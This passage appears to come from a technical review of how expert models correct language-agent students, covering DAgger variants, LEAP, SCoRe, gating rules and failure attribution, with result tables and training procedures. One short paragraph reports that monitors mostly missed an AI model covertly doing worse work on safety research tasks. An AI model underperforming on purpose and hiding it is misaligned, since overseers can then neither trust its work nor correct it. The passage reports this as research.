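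A weaker expert sometimes worked as well as a stronger one. With Llama 3 8B as both student and expert, success on ALFWorld rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then 91.8%, the same as with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had written the reasons in the original demonstrations but took no part in these corrections. On WebShop, where the hidden information reveals less of the solution, the same setup raised the score only from 29.4 to 39.8.

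GPT-4o also kept correcting the ALFWorld student after the student had overtaken it. The student scored 91.0% after the first round, 83.6% after the second, and 91.8% after the third. A nominally weaker expert therefore did improve a stronger student in the third round, but most of that gain recovered what the student had lost in the second.

### When the expert knows too much

An expert that knows the answer may take actions that the student has no grounds for. Suppose a customer with four open orders asks an agent to cancel "my order". The expert has the reference solution and immediately cancels the right one. Over many such tasks, the contexts look alike, but the expert cancels each of the four orders equally often. From these labels, the student can at best learn to pick an order at random, so it cancels the wrong one three times out of four. It could find out which order to cancel by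 asking the customer, which would take one more turn. But the expert never needs to ask, so the data contain no examples of asking, and collecting more data from this expert would not help.

LEAP's prompt is meant to prevent this. In the order example, an expert following the prompt's rules would write that several orders are open and that the agent should ask which one the customer means.

To test how much the restriction matters, Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the prompt, each allowing freer use of the hidden information than the last, and ran one round of ALFWorld training with each. The success rate was 73.1% with the most restrictive version, 91% with the middle one, and 5.2% with the freest. The student had achieved 65.7% before any corrections.

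One of their tasks, putting two kettles in a cabinet, shows the difference. The most restricted expert told the student to look in cabinets, which was sensible but wrong. The freest told it to go to stove burner 4 because the kettle was there. The middle one also chose burner 4, but explained that kettles are more often on burners or countertops than in drawers. That reason supports trying a burner, but not burner 4 in particular, so the rewritten advice is still partly a guess. A wrong guess in ALFWorld usually wastes a turn or two, but an agent should not guess when the action is cancelling an order.

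The theory behind LEAP extends the DAgger bound. In the same notation, where u is the cost of the worst single mistake,

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uT(ε + γ).

Here ε is the average difference between the expert's choices and those of the best student that sees only the context. The term γ is a learning error that shrinks over the rounds. More hidden information lowers the expert's own cost but raises ε, so an intermediate amount is best.

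The paper also derives a way to find this balance without relying on a prompt. The expert proposes several corrections, and the developer ranks each one by

log P(with hidden information) + λ · log P(without it),

where P is the probability that the expert gives to the correction and λ sets how much groundedness counts. In the order example, suppose the informed expert gives cancelling order 3 a probability of 0.9 and asking 0.1, while the same expert without the solution gives them 0.05 and 0.8. With λ equal to 1, the ranking compares 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and asking wins. Choudhury and Sodhi could not get these probabilities from GPT-4o, so they used the prompt as an approximation.

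Later methods limit the problem in other ways. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) matches the expert's feedback to what a search agent has found so far. *What and When to Distill* (2026) gradually removes the expert's signal during training, so that rewards from the environment determine the final behaviour. Instead of using imitation, *Le Critique* (2026) gives the hidden information to a separate model that predicts how well a rollout will end, which makes reinforcement learning less noisy. The effect of imitation can also depend on the student. An expert that already knows the answer stops hesitating. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, copying such an expert harms models that reason at length but helps ordinary instruction-following models.

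When Zeng and colleagues took away their expert's hidden information, namely the reference actions and scoring criteria, success on the customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points across three students. The smallest student's success rate dropped from 46.6% to 34.2%, still well above its 24.5% before training.

### Experts in situations they would not have entered

A DAgger expert has to choose good actions in contexts it would rarely reach by its own actions. An early test with a language model as the expert went badly. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to improve 770-million-parameter students trained by behaviour cloning. The tasks came from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school experiments) and Touchdown, where the agent follows directions through street scenes described in words.

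GPT-4 was tried in three roles. In the first, it chose the next action during a rollout. In the second, it labelled past turns in batches, as in DAgger. In the third, it only judged which of the student's actions had been productive. A small feedback model learned to imitate those judgements, and the student then trained on whichever of its own actions the feedback model approved.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
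|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4 chooses the next action | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 labels past turns (DAgger) | 55.2% | 22.5% | 50.2% |
| Learned feedback | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |

The DAgger-style labels made every student worse. But GPT-4, prompted without examples, could complete only 1% to 3% of these tasks, so the experiment tested a poor expert and doesn't show how a good one would do in unfamiliar situations. GPT-4 was much better at judging steps than at choosing them. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, 78% to 100% of the steps GPT-4 had called productive really were. The gap was widest in ScienceWorld, where an agent has about 1,900 possible actions at a typical step and recognising a good one is far easier than finding it.

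An expert that can do a task from scratch can be worse at continuing someone else's attempt. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter expert on mathematics problems. It solved 57.8% from scratch and 53.7% when continuing a smaller student's partial solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the from-scratch score to 61.6% but the continuation score only to 54.2%, so a better benchmark score barely improved the expert as a corrector. Training the expert on continuing the student's partial solutions instead raised the scores to 60.2% and 56.7%. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the expert's accuracy drops markedly as it inherits more of a failing attempt.

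Zhao and Yu (2026) made the most direct measurement for agents in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*. They ran a 4-billion-parameter student and picked the turns, from the fifth onwards, where its reasoning differed most from that of a 9-billion-parameter expert. The expert then took over from the student at each of these turns, eight times per turn.

| Environment | Expert from the start | Student from the chosen turns | Expert from the same turns | Lost rollouts that at least one takeover rescued |
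|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 63.1% | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 33.5% | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 32.0% | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

Zhao and Yu emphasise that the expert still did better than the student from these turns, but the margin was only 4 to 9 points. In all three environments, the expert also succeeded less often from these turns than from the start of the task, by a wide margin in WebShop. This second comparison is rough, because the chosen turns come from the student's most unusual moments. Even so, a single takeover from such a point fails more often than it succeeds, so a developer should check the result before training on it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues, for example, keep a correction only if the student then completes the task. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) gives another reason for this check, which is that a good action helps only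 if the student can carry on from where it leads.

Correction is difficult partly because experts overlook errors already in the context. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, used a copy of the student with written task guidance as the expert. Between 83% and 85% of the student's contexts contained an earlier uncorrected error, compared with 14% to 19% of the expert's own. The expert recognised a smaller share of these errors in the student's contexts than in its own, but it dealt with the ones it recognised about equally often in both. It also did much worse when it finished a turn the student had begun. With Qwen3-8B, 80% of the expert's actions were appropriate when it wrote the whole turn, but only 56% when it continued from the student's reasoning and half of the command. Corrections should therefore replace the whole turn.

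Giving the expert a more reliable account of the situation helps. *State-OPD* (2026) found that leaving the student's old reasoning in the context distorts the expert's guidance. *When History Lies* (2026) tests tool use after misleading conversations. In that test, showing the expert the true state raised the student's score from 0.756 to 0.870.

Despite these weaknesses, training on an expert's work can help a student more when the expert starts from the student's situations rather than its own. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter command-line agent on continuations by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Averaged over three training runs, the agent solved 33.3% of tasks when the continuations started from the agent's attempts and 29.2% when they started from GLM-5.2's attempts.

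An expert that performs a task well may still be poor at scoring a student's attempts. In on-policy distillation, the expert rates each token without seeing how the rollout ends. Zhao and Yu found that it tolerated hesitation and repeated searching, since one more look always seems reasonable. Students trained on these scores ran out of turns in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld rollouts and more than half of WebShop rollouts. When Zhao and Yu added one of the expert's successful takeovers to its context, it rated the delays lower. They then fine-tuned the expert to give these better-informed scores without the takeover in its context. On ALFWorld, this raised the 4-billion-parameter student's success rate from 65.8% to 81.9%, well above the expert's 63.1%.

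### Agents that match or exceed their expert

The same experiments include an expert that was much worse than its students. In this set-up, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed only 2.9% of WebShop tasks, while an untrained student with 8 billion parameters completed 23.6%. Plain on-policy distillation from this expert lowered the student's success to 20.3%. With the repair to the expert's scores, the student reached 30.4%. These figures come from one training run each, but they suggest that a weak expert can teach a stronger student if its good advice is separated from its bad, which was done here by an automatic check on the takeovers.

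*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to identify a weak model's correct labels from its internal activity, and the stronger student learns only from those labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a weak agent explores and the environment shows which attempts succeed, so the stronger model can learn from both successes and failures. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses the weak model only to comment on the strong model's answers. The strong model is then trained to behave without the comments as it does when it can see them.

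A model can also correct itself if it has reference actions or other extra information about the task. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B trained on critiques it had written with such information, and gained 4.3 points on the customer-service tasks and 7.9 on WebShop. But this information can exist only if someone already knows the right outcome.

None of these methods corrects a mistake that goes unnoticed. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its monitors mostly missed cases in which GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so. Missed mistakes can also become training data. Zeng and colleagues assume that every turn the expert does not flag is correct and train the student to repeat it, though at a tenth of the normal weight.

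AI assistance may help a human corrector notice more mistakes. Zhong and colleagues extended their feedback model to explain its judgements, summarise what the agent was doing and suggest improvements, so that a person could check the data before training. The longer output hardly affected the model's agreement with GPT-4, which fell from 93.2 to 92.0 out of 100 on ALFWorld. They did not test whether the explanations helped people catch more mistakes.

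## Deciding when the expert steps in

A gating rule determines when the expert steps in. It sets whose action the environment receives at each turn and which turns become training data. In DAgger these are independent, because a weighted coin toss picks who acts and the expert labels every turn regardless. Most later rules link them, so the expert labels only the turns where it intervenes.

### Rules that ignore where the mistake is

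If the expert labels every turn, nobody has to decide where the student went wrong. The labels cover every situation the student reaches, including stalls and the long stretches after a mistake, and DAgger's guarantee applies. But the labels are untested, because the environment usually receives the student's action instead of the expert's. Lauffer and colleagues point out that this leaves no obvious way to check an expert's action against the project's tests. The expert also never sees the output of its own suggestion, and has to give its next label in the context that the student's action produced.

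Lauffer and colleagues use a random turn instead. They draw a number between 0 and 30, and the expert takes over for good at that turn. The software converts the history to the expert's usual format, without indicating that another model produced the earlier turns. Because the expert continues to the end of the task, tests can check the result, and only takeovers that pass enter the training data. If a student's first serious mistake comes at around turn 10, about two-thirds of the draws fall after it, so the expert often has something to repair even though nobody looked for the mistake. Very early draws produce little more than demonstrations, and a rollout that ends before the drawn turn provides no takeover to train on. Control never returns to the student, so the data also don't include what the student would have done after being helped once.

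If the outcome can be checked automatically, the developer can send only failed rollouts to the expert, as LEAP does. This reduces the number of expert calls, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing which turns to correct within each rollout. Checking only failed rollouts also misses mistakes in successful ones, which Zhao et al. found were common in their command-line runs. In He et al., the expert also reviews successful rollouts, because the student may have recovered from a mistake by luck.

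### Letting a person decide

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a human driver decide when to step in. The student drives until the person sees it entering a dangerous situation. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. The method adds only the actions from these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues wanted to avoid DAgger's random switching of control between expert and student. When a steering wheel responds to a human driver on only some time steps, it feels delayed. Drivers then overcorrect, and the overcorrections become labels. In simulation, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every student started from behaviour cloning on 10,000 labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The human-gated student learned faster and more steadily than the students trained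 by DAgger or by further cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the student was in control more of the time, and the researchers suspect that the labels had got worse.

This rule covers mistakes that the expert notices in time. Kelly and colleagues warn against using it where a person cannot quickly recognise danger. In software repair, the agent waits while the person reads, so speed matters less, but mistakes are harder to notice. Someone watching live would probably have missed the silent failure that led GPT-5 to build a website in the wrong directory.

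HG-DAgger also records the student's uncertainty at each takeover. The student consists of several neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measures its uncertainty. The average uncertainty over the last quarter of the takeovers serves as a threshold above which the student's driving is suspect. Kelly and colleagues used this threshold to assess the trained student and proposed that it could later trigger a handover automatically.

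### Learned triggers in robotics

With a learned trigger, the system asks for help and nobody has to watch it continuously. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced, predicts disagreement. It calls a situation unsafe if

‖student's action − expert's action‖² > τ,

where the action is a steering angle and τ is a chosen threshold. A classifier learns to predict this from the camera image without consulting the expert. When it predicts disagreement, the expert drives, and only those situations enter the training data. In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger and produced a better driver. Zhang and Cho also suggest that methods which start an expert takeover at a random time could start it at the flagged moment instead. The same change would fit the random takeovers in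 software repair.

SafeDAgger tends to pass control back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put a price on this:

burden = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the expert performs. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 against 40. A person who must read 30 turns of someone else's work before each takeover has a very large L.

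LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to reduce how often control switches between the student and the expert. The expert takes over when the classifier predicts a large disagreement between them, and keeps control until the disagreement falls below a second, lower threshold. During this time, the system measures the disagreement directly by comparing the expert's action with the one the student proposes. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's movements so that the data cover neighbouring situations, but this noise has no natural counterpart in typed commands. On three simulated control tasks, LazyDAgger matched DAgger's performance with 88% fewer expert actions and switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger.

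A large disagreement can be harmless, however. A robot arm moving through empty space may take many paths, whereas one closing on an object may not. Novelty has the opposite weakness, since a robot can fail in a thoroughly familiar spot that demands precision. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore call the expert if either of two measures is high. One is novelty, measured by the spread of answers among several copies of the student. The other is risk, defined as

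risk = 1 − Q,

where Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal from here, with later success counting for less.

Instead of tuning these thresholds, the operator chooses a budget, say 5% of time steps, and the system sets each threshold at the level that 5% of earlier situations exceeded. The budget is approximate because either measure can trigger a call for help, so between 5% and 10% of those earlier situations would have qualified. The expert hands back control once the student's proposed actions are close enough to the expert's and the risk is below its median. In a study with ten people supervising three simulated robots, the rule also lowered the operators' workload.

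### Which signals a language agent offers

Each of these triggers has some equivalent for a language agent, but the equivalents are weaker or dearer.

| Robotics signal | Closest equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A watching expert (HG-DAgger) | A person or model that reads each turn as it happens | Many errors look normal when the agent makes them |
| Disagreement (SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger) | The expert's token probabilities, or a comparison of the two actions | Different commands can do the same job |
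| Novelty (ThriftyDAgger) | Distance from the contexts in demonstrations, or the spread among several trained students | An unusual context may be harmless, and extra copies of a large model are expensive |
| Risk (ThriftyDAgger) | A model that predicts from the context whether the rollout will succeed | It needs many rollouts with known outcomes |

The difference between a student's steering angle and an expert's is a number, but there is no such subtraction for text commands. He et al. count a turn as a mistake if the student's action differs from the expert's. They found that two search queries rarely match word for word, so in search tasks nearly every turn the expert singles out counts as a mistake.

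The student's uncertainty is easy to measure but probably not much use by itself. In the ALFWorld replays, the student was almost certain of its pivotal mistakes, so a rule that calls the expert only when the student is uncertain would have missed most of them. Several separately trained students might disagree where a single student is confident, but that experiment did not test this.

Language agents do produce some signals that most robots lack, such as error messages, failed tests and exact repetition. Lauffer and colleagues discard trajectories in which the agent repeats an identical action three times in a row or issues 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. A system could use the same two conditions to call the expert during a rollout, which would catch many stalls. Other mistakes produce no such signal until many steps later, as the command-line runs showed.

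A trigger could instead fire when evidence contradicts the agent's assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of language agents. In 72% of them, the record contained such evidence before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate model that checks each tool result against the current plan might have caught some of these errors, but Claude was annotating runs already known to have failed, and a live monitor would not have that information.

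The biggest difference from robotics is that a developer can often restore a language agent's environment to an earlier turn. An expert has to help a robot before it drops a glass, but can let a software agent finish its attempt and fail, then go back to the turn that caused the failure.

### SCoRe: correcting the first error in hindsight

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, built a complete training method on this idea, called SCoRe (Student-Centered One-step Reinforcement). The students have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the expert is Qwen2.5-72B. They solve mathematics problems by running Python and answer factual questions by searching the web, in at most eight steps. Training proceeds as follows:

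1. The student learns the basic format by cloning about 4,100 expert demonstrations, roughly a fifth of the data.
2. It attempts new tasks alone. The expert reads each complete attempt alongside the true answer. If the attempt failed, the expert names the earliest wrong step, explains the error and writes a replacement for that step only.
3. The student continues from the replacement. If it goes wrong again, the expert corrects the next error, up to five times. The trajectory counts as training data only if the student reaches the right answer.
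4. The student trains on about 10,000 of the resulting trajectories.
5. Reinforcement learning then starts from the step before the student's original error instead of from the beginning of the task. A correct final answer earns the full reward. Failing that, reproducing the expert's correction earns 0.5, and a well-formed step that at least avoids the old error earns 0.1.

In one geometry problem, a triangle has two equal sides and one angle of 22.5°. The student assigned the second 22.5° to the wrong corner and computed 135° for the angle it needed. The expert replaced that step, and the student then worked out the remaining angles and got the correct answer, 45°. Most failed tasks needed only one such correction.

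| Training | Mathematics and factual questions (Qwen2.5-7B) | Longer web research (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| SCoRe, without reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Cloning, then standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| Cloning, then a variant for agents (ARPO) | 49.2 | 25.8 |
| SCoRe, complete | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| The 72B expert, untrained | 51.1 | 27.3 |

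The first column shows average scores over eight benchmarks, and the second shows averages over four. With the same number of training tasks, fine-tuning on corrections beat cloning by about 3 points, but most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Knowing where the first error lies also helped reinforcement learning. Starting it from the beginning of each task lowered the first-column average from 52.3 to 48.4, and removing the partial rewards lowered it to 49.7. Doubling the corrected data for fine-tuning brought no clear benefit.

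The student failed some tasks even after five corrections. The researchers kept 200 of these tasks out of training. Fine-tuning on other corrections raised the success rate on them from zero to 17% in mathematics and 20% in search, and reinforcement learning raised it to 24% and 26%.

The over-informed expert is also a problem for SCoRe's check on corrections. The expert knows the answer, and checking the outcome cannot detect when a correction supplies it. One question asks which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. The student found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award and answered with that. The reference answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, so the expert replaced the step with a search for "Deep Purple Rock and Roll Hall of Fame". The student then gave the expected answer and the correction passed, although nothing in the question favoured one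 honour over the other.

The method also deletes the student's wrong step, and the expert is told not to write as though it were correcting a mistake. The finished trajectory therefore shows the student avoiding an error in a context it reached itself, but not recovering from one. Lyu and colleagues derive a bound on total cost that grows as Tε, like DAgger's. The bound assumes that the student errs with probability at most ε in all the situations it reaches, including failure states that the training data omit. They describe the result as conditional on its assumptions, not as a guarantee.

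### The case for labelling every turn

Lyu and colleagues argue that DAgger's rule, which requires the expert to respond at every turn, does not suit language agents. Many actions cannot be judged until a tool returns a result or the task fails, but the expert has to label them before then. DAgger also treats every label as correct, whereas SCoRe discards corrections that do not lead to success.

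The first objection applies to judging the student's action, which DAgger does not require. The expert labels a context with the action it would take there, and it can do this without knowing whether the student's choice was wrong. The expert can also label after the student has finished. LEAP's expert read each failed ALFWorld rollout to the end first, which let it use hindsight and still label every turn. The second objection is stronger, because some of the expert's actions would also prove wrong later and no outcome exposes them.

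Labelling every turn also spares the expert from having to find the error. The data include labels for whichever turn decided the outcome and for the failure states that follow. Lauffer and colleagues concede that their takeovers lose DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because once the expert has control, the student's actions no longer determine which situations arise.

SCoRe's experiments compare the two approaches only indirectly. On-policy distillation, which covers every turn, averaged 24.2 on the web-research benchmarks, against 25.4 for fine-tuning on SCoRe's corrections. The four benchmarks have 903 test questions in total, which gives each average a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the 1.2-point gap is weak evidence. The two methods also used different experts. Better evidence for concentrating on the first error is that reinforcement learning with expert ratings at every step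 reached 25.5, while the full SCoRe method reached 30.5. But ratings don't show the student what to do instead, so this comparison is indirect too. Nobody has yet trained the same student with the same expert and varied only whether the labels cover every turn or just the first error.

### How accurately experts can find the error

Correcting the first error requires finding it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark usually used to test this ability. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language agents, with human labels for the agent responsible and the decisive step. Of these runs, 126 come from small teams assembled by a program, and the other 58, which are much longer, come from one hand-built system.

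| Method | Exact step, program-assembled teams | Exact step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 17.2% |
| Opus 5, judging step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5 with an influence graph | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The first two rows come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which also found that a simple text search for error messages, retries and repetition did as well as GPT-4o on the long runs. The last two come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read each long run in one go and found the right step in only 6.9% of cases but named the right agent in 59.8%. Training a model for the task can help. The one in *StepFinder* (2026) was more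 than three times as accurate as step-by-step prompting on the long runs.

In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step judging found the exact error step in 22% to 27% of all Who&When runs, but came within one step in about 42% and within three steps in about 60%.

The benchmark accounts for some of the errors. Wang and colleagues re-examined 88 of its runs and placed the origin of the failure before the labelled step in 37. The benchmark labels the step whose correction would have saved the run, whereas Wang and colleagues label the earliest departure that led to the failure. They also scanned the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 long runs had ended when a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, after which the surrounding software issued an answer that no agent had written. Correcting an agent's step may not rescue such a run. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When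 Pro, whose makers inserted one error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Results for computer use are similar. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 204 failed attempts at desktop tasks, in which the agent reads screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard. Two people independently chose the same step as the root cause in 85.8% of cases, though both were checking a program's proposals, which may have raised their agreement. On the 144 failures by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model that could inspect individual steps found the exact root-cause step in 25% to 29% of cases and came within two steps of it in 45% to 48%.

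An approximate location of the error may still be useful. The same researchers restarted those failed attempts just before the supposed error. The agent completed 13.9% of them when given only the history, 28.5% when given a diagnosis by a machine that also chose the restart point, and 31.9% when given a human diagnosis. In a more tightly controlled version, the three figures were 12.5%, 21.5% and 29.2%. Better diagnosis therefore probably helps, but machine diagnosis, which usually misses the exact step, still produced at least half of the improvement that human diagnosis did.

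The highest published figure comes from a more forgiving test. He et al. let each expert flag up to five turns per rollout and counted a success if any of them fell within one turn of the first pivotal mistake. Their experts succeeded in 77.8% of failed ALFWorld rollouts that contained such a mistake, with 71.1% for the 30-billion-parameter expert and 84.4% for the 122-billion-parameter expert. Five flagged turns, with a one-turn margin on either side of each, can cover half of a 30-turn rollout, and picking the same number of turns at random succeeded in 33.6% and 28.1% of cases, respectively. The experts did far better than chance, but a developer who corrected every flagged turn would also correct some that were fine.

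In a method like SCoRe, an expert that picks the wrong step to correct mostly wastes effort, because the student usually fails again and the attempt is left out of the training data. An expert that flags several possible steps is therefore good enough if the developer can replay the task from each one and keep whichever correction works. Without both a restorable environment and a reliable way to check the outcome, labelling every turn is safer than trusting a single guess.

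### Whether later switches teach more

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that a student model learns more from expert takeovers that start later. They sorted their takeovers into three groups by the turn when the expert stepped in, took 372 from each, and added 372 demonstrations to each group. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter student on each set and tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

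| Expert takes over at turn | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | 31.0% |
| 7–15 | 32.4% |
| 16–30 | 32.6% |

The data do not support the conclusion. With 500 tasks and a success rate near 32%, the standard error of each figure is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points. The early and late groups differ by 1.6 points, or eight tasks. All three students faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but a lead of eight would be statistically significant only if the two students' results differed on at most about 16 of the 500 tasks. Separately trained models almost certainly differ on more. Retraining with another random seed could also shift the scores.

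The student had solved 31.2% before this training, so there was hardly any improvement to attribute to early or late takeovers. The groups also differ in more than timing. A takeover at turn 20 can only happen in a rollout the student has not yet finished, which favours longer tasks, and it leaves fewer expert turns to learn from.

Timing relative to the mistake matters more than the turn number. In the ALFWorld replays, correcting the pivotal turn rescued between 57% and 63% of the rollouts whether the mistake came early, in the middle or late, while a single expert action at an arbitrary later turn helped far less. Timing also mattered in training. A 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded 73.7% of the time when He and colleagues gave it hints at and just after the detected mistakes, but 62.6% when they gave the hints at random turns. This result does not count against random takeovers,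 because the hints were isolated, whereas in a takeover the expert keeps acting and repairs earlier mistakes. To find out whether timing matters for takeovers, a developer would have to group them by the number of turns since the student's first mistake.

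## Two full procedures for collecting corrections and training on them

Li et al. and Lauffer et al. (ICML 2026) have each published a complete procedure for correcting a software-repair agent. Li et al. use a weighted random choice at each turn to decide whether the student or the expert acts, and the expert labels every turn, whoever acts. Lauffer et al. let the student work alone until a random turn, when the expert takes over and finishes the task. They call the resulting data on-policy expert corrections.

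Both procedures end in ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text that the expert wrote, so the expert can be a commercial model that does not release its token probabilities. The main settings were these:

| | Labelling every turn (Li and colleagues) | Takeovers (Lauffer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already cloned |
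| Expert | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | SWE-agent-LM-32B for the smaller student, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the larger |
| Training tasks | 2,338 from SWE-Gym | 4,121 from SWE-smith for the smaller student, 2,308 for the larger |
| Agent software | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
| Longest text in training | 64,000 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.000003, constant | 0.00005, falling over the run |
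| Passes over the data | 3 per round | 3 |

SWE-Gym and SWE-smith are collections of repair tasks that come with tests. OpenHands and SWE-agent run the agent's loop and give the agent tools for searching, editing and executing code.

### Labelling every turn

One round of the procedure by Li and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Start 512 repair tasks.
2. At every turn, send the current context to the expert and save its reply, which contains reasoning and a tool call. This reply is the label.
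3. Toss a coin that picks the expert with probability β. If it picks the expert, run the label. Otherwise, have the student write its own turn from the same context, and run that.
4. Add the executed turn and the tool's output to the context. Continue until the agent submits a change or reaches 100 turns.
5. Discard rollouts that do not end in a valid submission.
6. Train the student on the remaining labels, then start the next round with the updated student.

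Li and colleagues ran five rounds on four A100 graphics processors. In round i, β was

βᵢ = max(0.6, 1 − 0.2(i − 1)),

which gives 1.0, then 0.8, then 0.6 for the last three rounds. The first round therefore consists of plain demonstrations and does the work of behaviour cloning.

The submission in step 5 does not have to pass the tests. The expert working alone passed them on only 29% of the training tasks, so requiring a pass would have removed most of the data. Without that requirement, many of the rollouts the student learns from probably end in a wrong fix.

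The procedure departs from DAgger, whose theory requires the average of β, the probability that the expert takes a given turn, to approach zero. Here β averages 0.72 over the five rounds and never falls below 0.6. In a 40-turn rollout at β = 0.6, the student takes about 16 turns, and its longest uninterrupted run is typically three or four. The chance that it would take 29 turns in a row, as it did in the yamllint repair, is about three in a trillion. The student can learn from the labels to recover from short detours, but the data contain practically no long stalls that it caused itself.

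The other difference is that DAgger retrains on everything collected so far, while Li and colleagues train for three passes over each new batch without reusing earlier ones. The student therefore retains what it learned in earlier rounds only through its weights.

They keep the expert's share high because a weak student wastes the expert's effort. The untrained 4-billion-parameter student submitted a change in only 52% of benchmark tasks. If it had acted alone in the first round, the expert would have spent much of its time labelling contexts in unproductive rollouts, and step 5 would then have discarded about half the rollouts.

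Li and colleagues also tested a variant closer to a takeover, named after AggreVaTe, a 2014 successor to DAgger. The student acts for a random number of turns between 0 and 40, and the expert takes the remaining turns. Longer student openings become more likely with each round. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they have the expert label the student's opening turns too.

If each of these labels became a separate training example with its full context, the student would process mostly repeated text. For a rollout of 40 turns that each add 1,000 tokens to the context, it would process 820,000 tokens. Li and colleagues pack the examples that share a history into one sequence, which would cut this to little more than 40,000 tokens plus the labels that were never executed. To match the result of separate training, the attention mask must keep later turns from attending to those unexecuted labels.

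### Handing the task to the expert

The takeover procedure needs a competent student to begin with, since the student's part of the rollout becomes the situation that the expert inherits. Lauffer and colleagues first trained their 32-billion-parameter student on 2,000 demonstrations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept 3,000 more for later. They then collected corrections like this:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 30.
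2. Let the student work until that turn. If it submits a change earlier, discard the rollout.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format, including the system message, the problem statement and all earlier tool calls.
4. Let the expert continue until it submits a change or runs out of turns.
5. Run the project's tests and discard the rollout if any fail.
6. Discard rollouts that contain long repetitions.
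7. Convert the remaining rollouts to the student's format, mix in demonstrations, and train on the expert's turns only.

The rewriting in step 3 matters because models differ in how they write tool calls. If an expert's own history contains an unfamiliar format, the expert may copy it and produce commands that the software cannot read.

The test filter left a usable share of the data, at least on tasks a model was known to be able to solve. In one pass over the 2,308 tasks, 62.3% of the takeovers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests, compared with 36% of the student's own attempts. On another 2,476 tasks, which were much harder, only 12% of the takeovers passed. A developer who needs 1,000 successful takeovers would need to start about 1,600 rollouts at the higher rate and about 8,300 at the lower one, before removing any for repetition.

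Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, gives a practical reason for switching only once, which is to avoid repeated computation. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so it can continue without reprocessing that text. According to Lauffer, an expert asked for one isolated action at every turn has to compute these results afresh each time, whereas an expert that takes over processes the student's history once and then continues normally. The same problem arises in training unless the developer uses a technique such as the packing described above.

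### One repair under both procedures

The yamllint repair comes from the takeover data. The student's 29 turns of rereading stay in the context during training, but the loss is computed only on the expert's turns.

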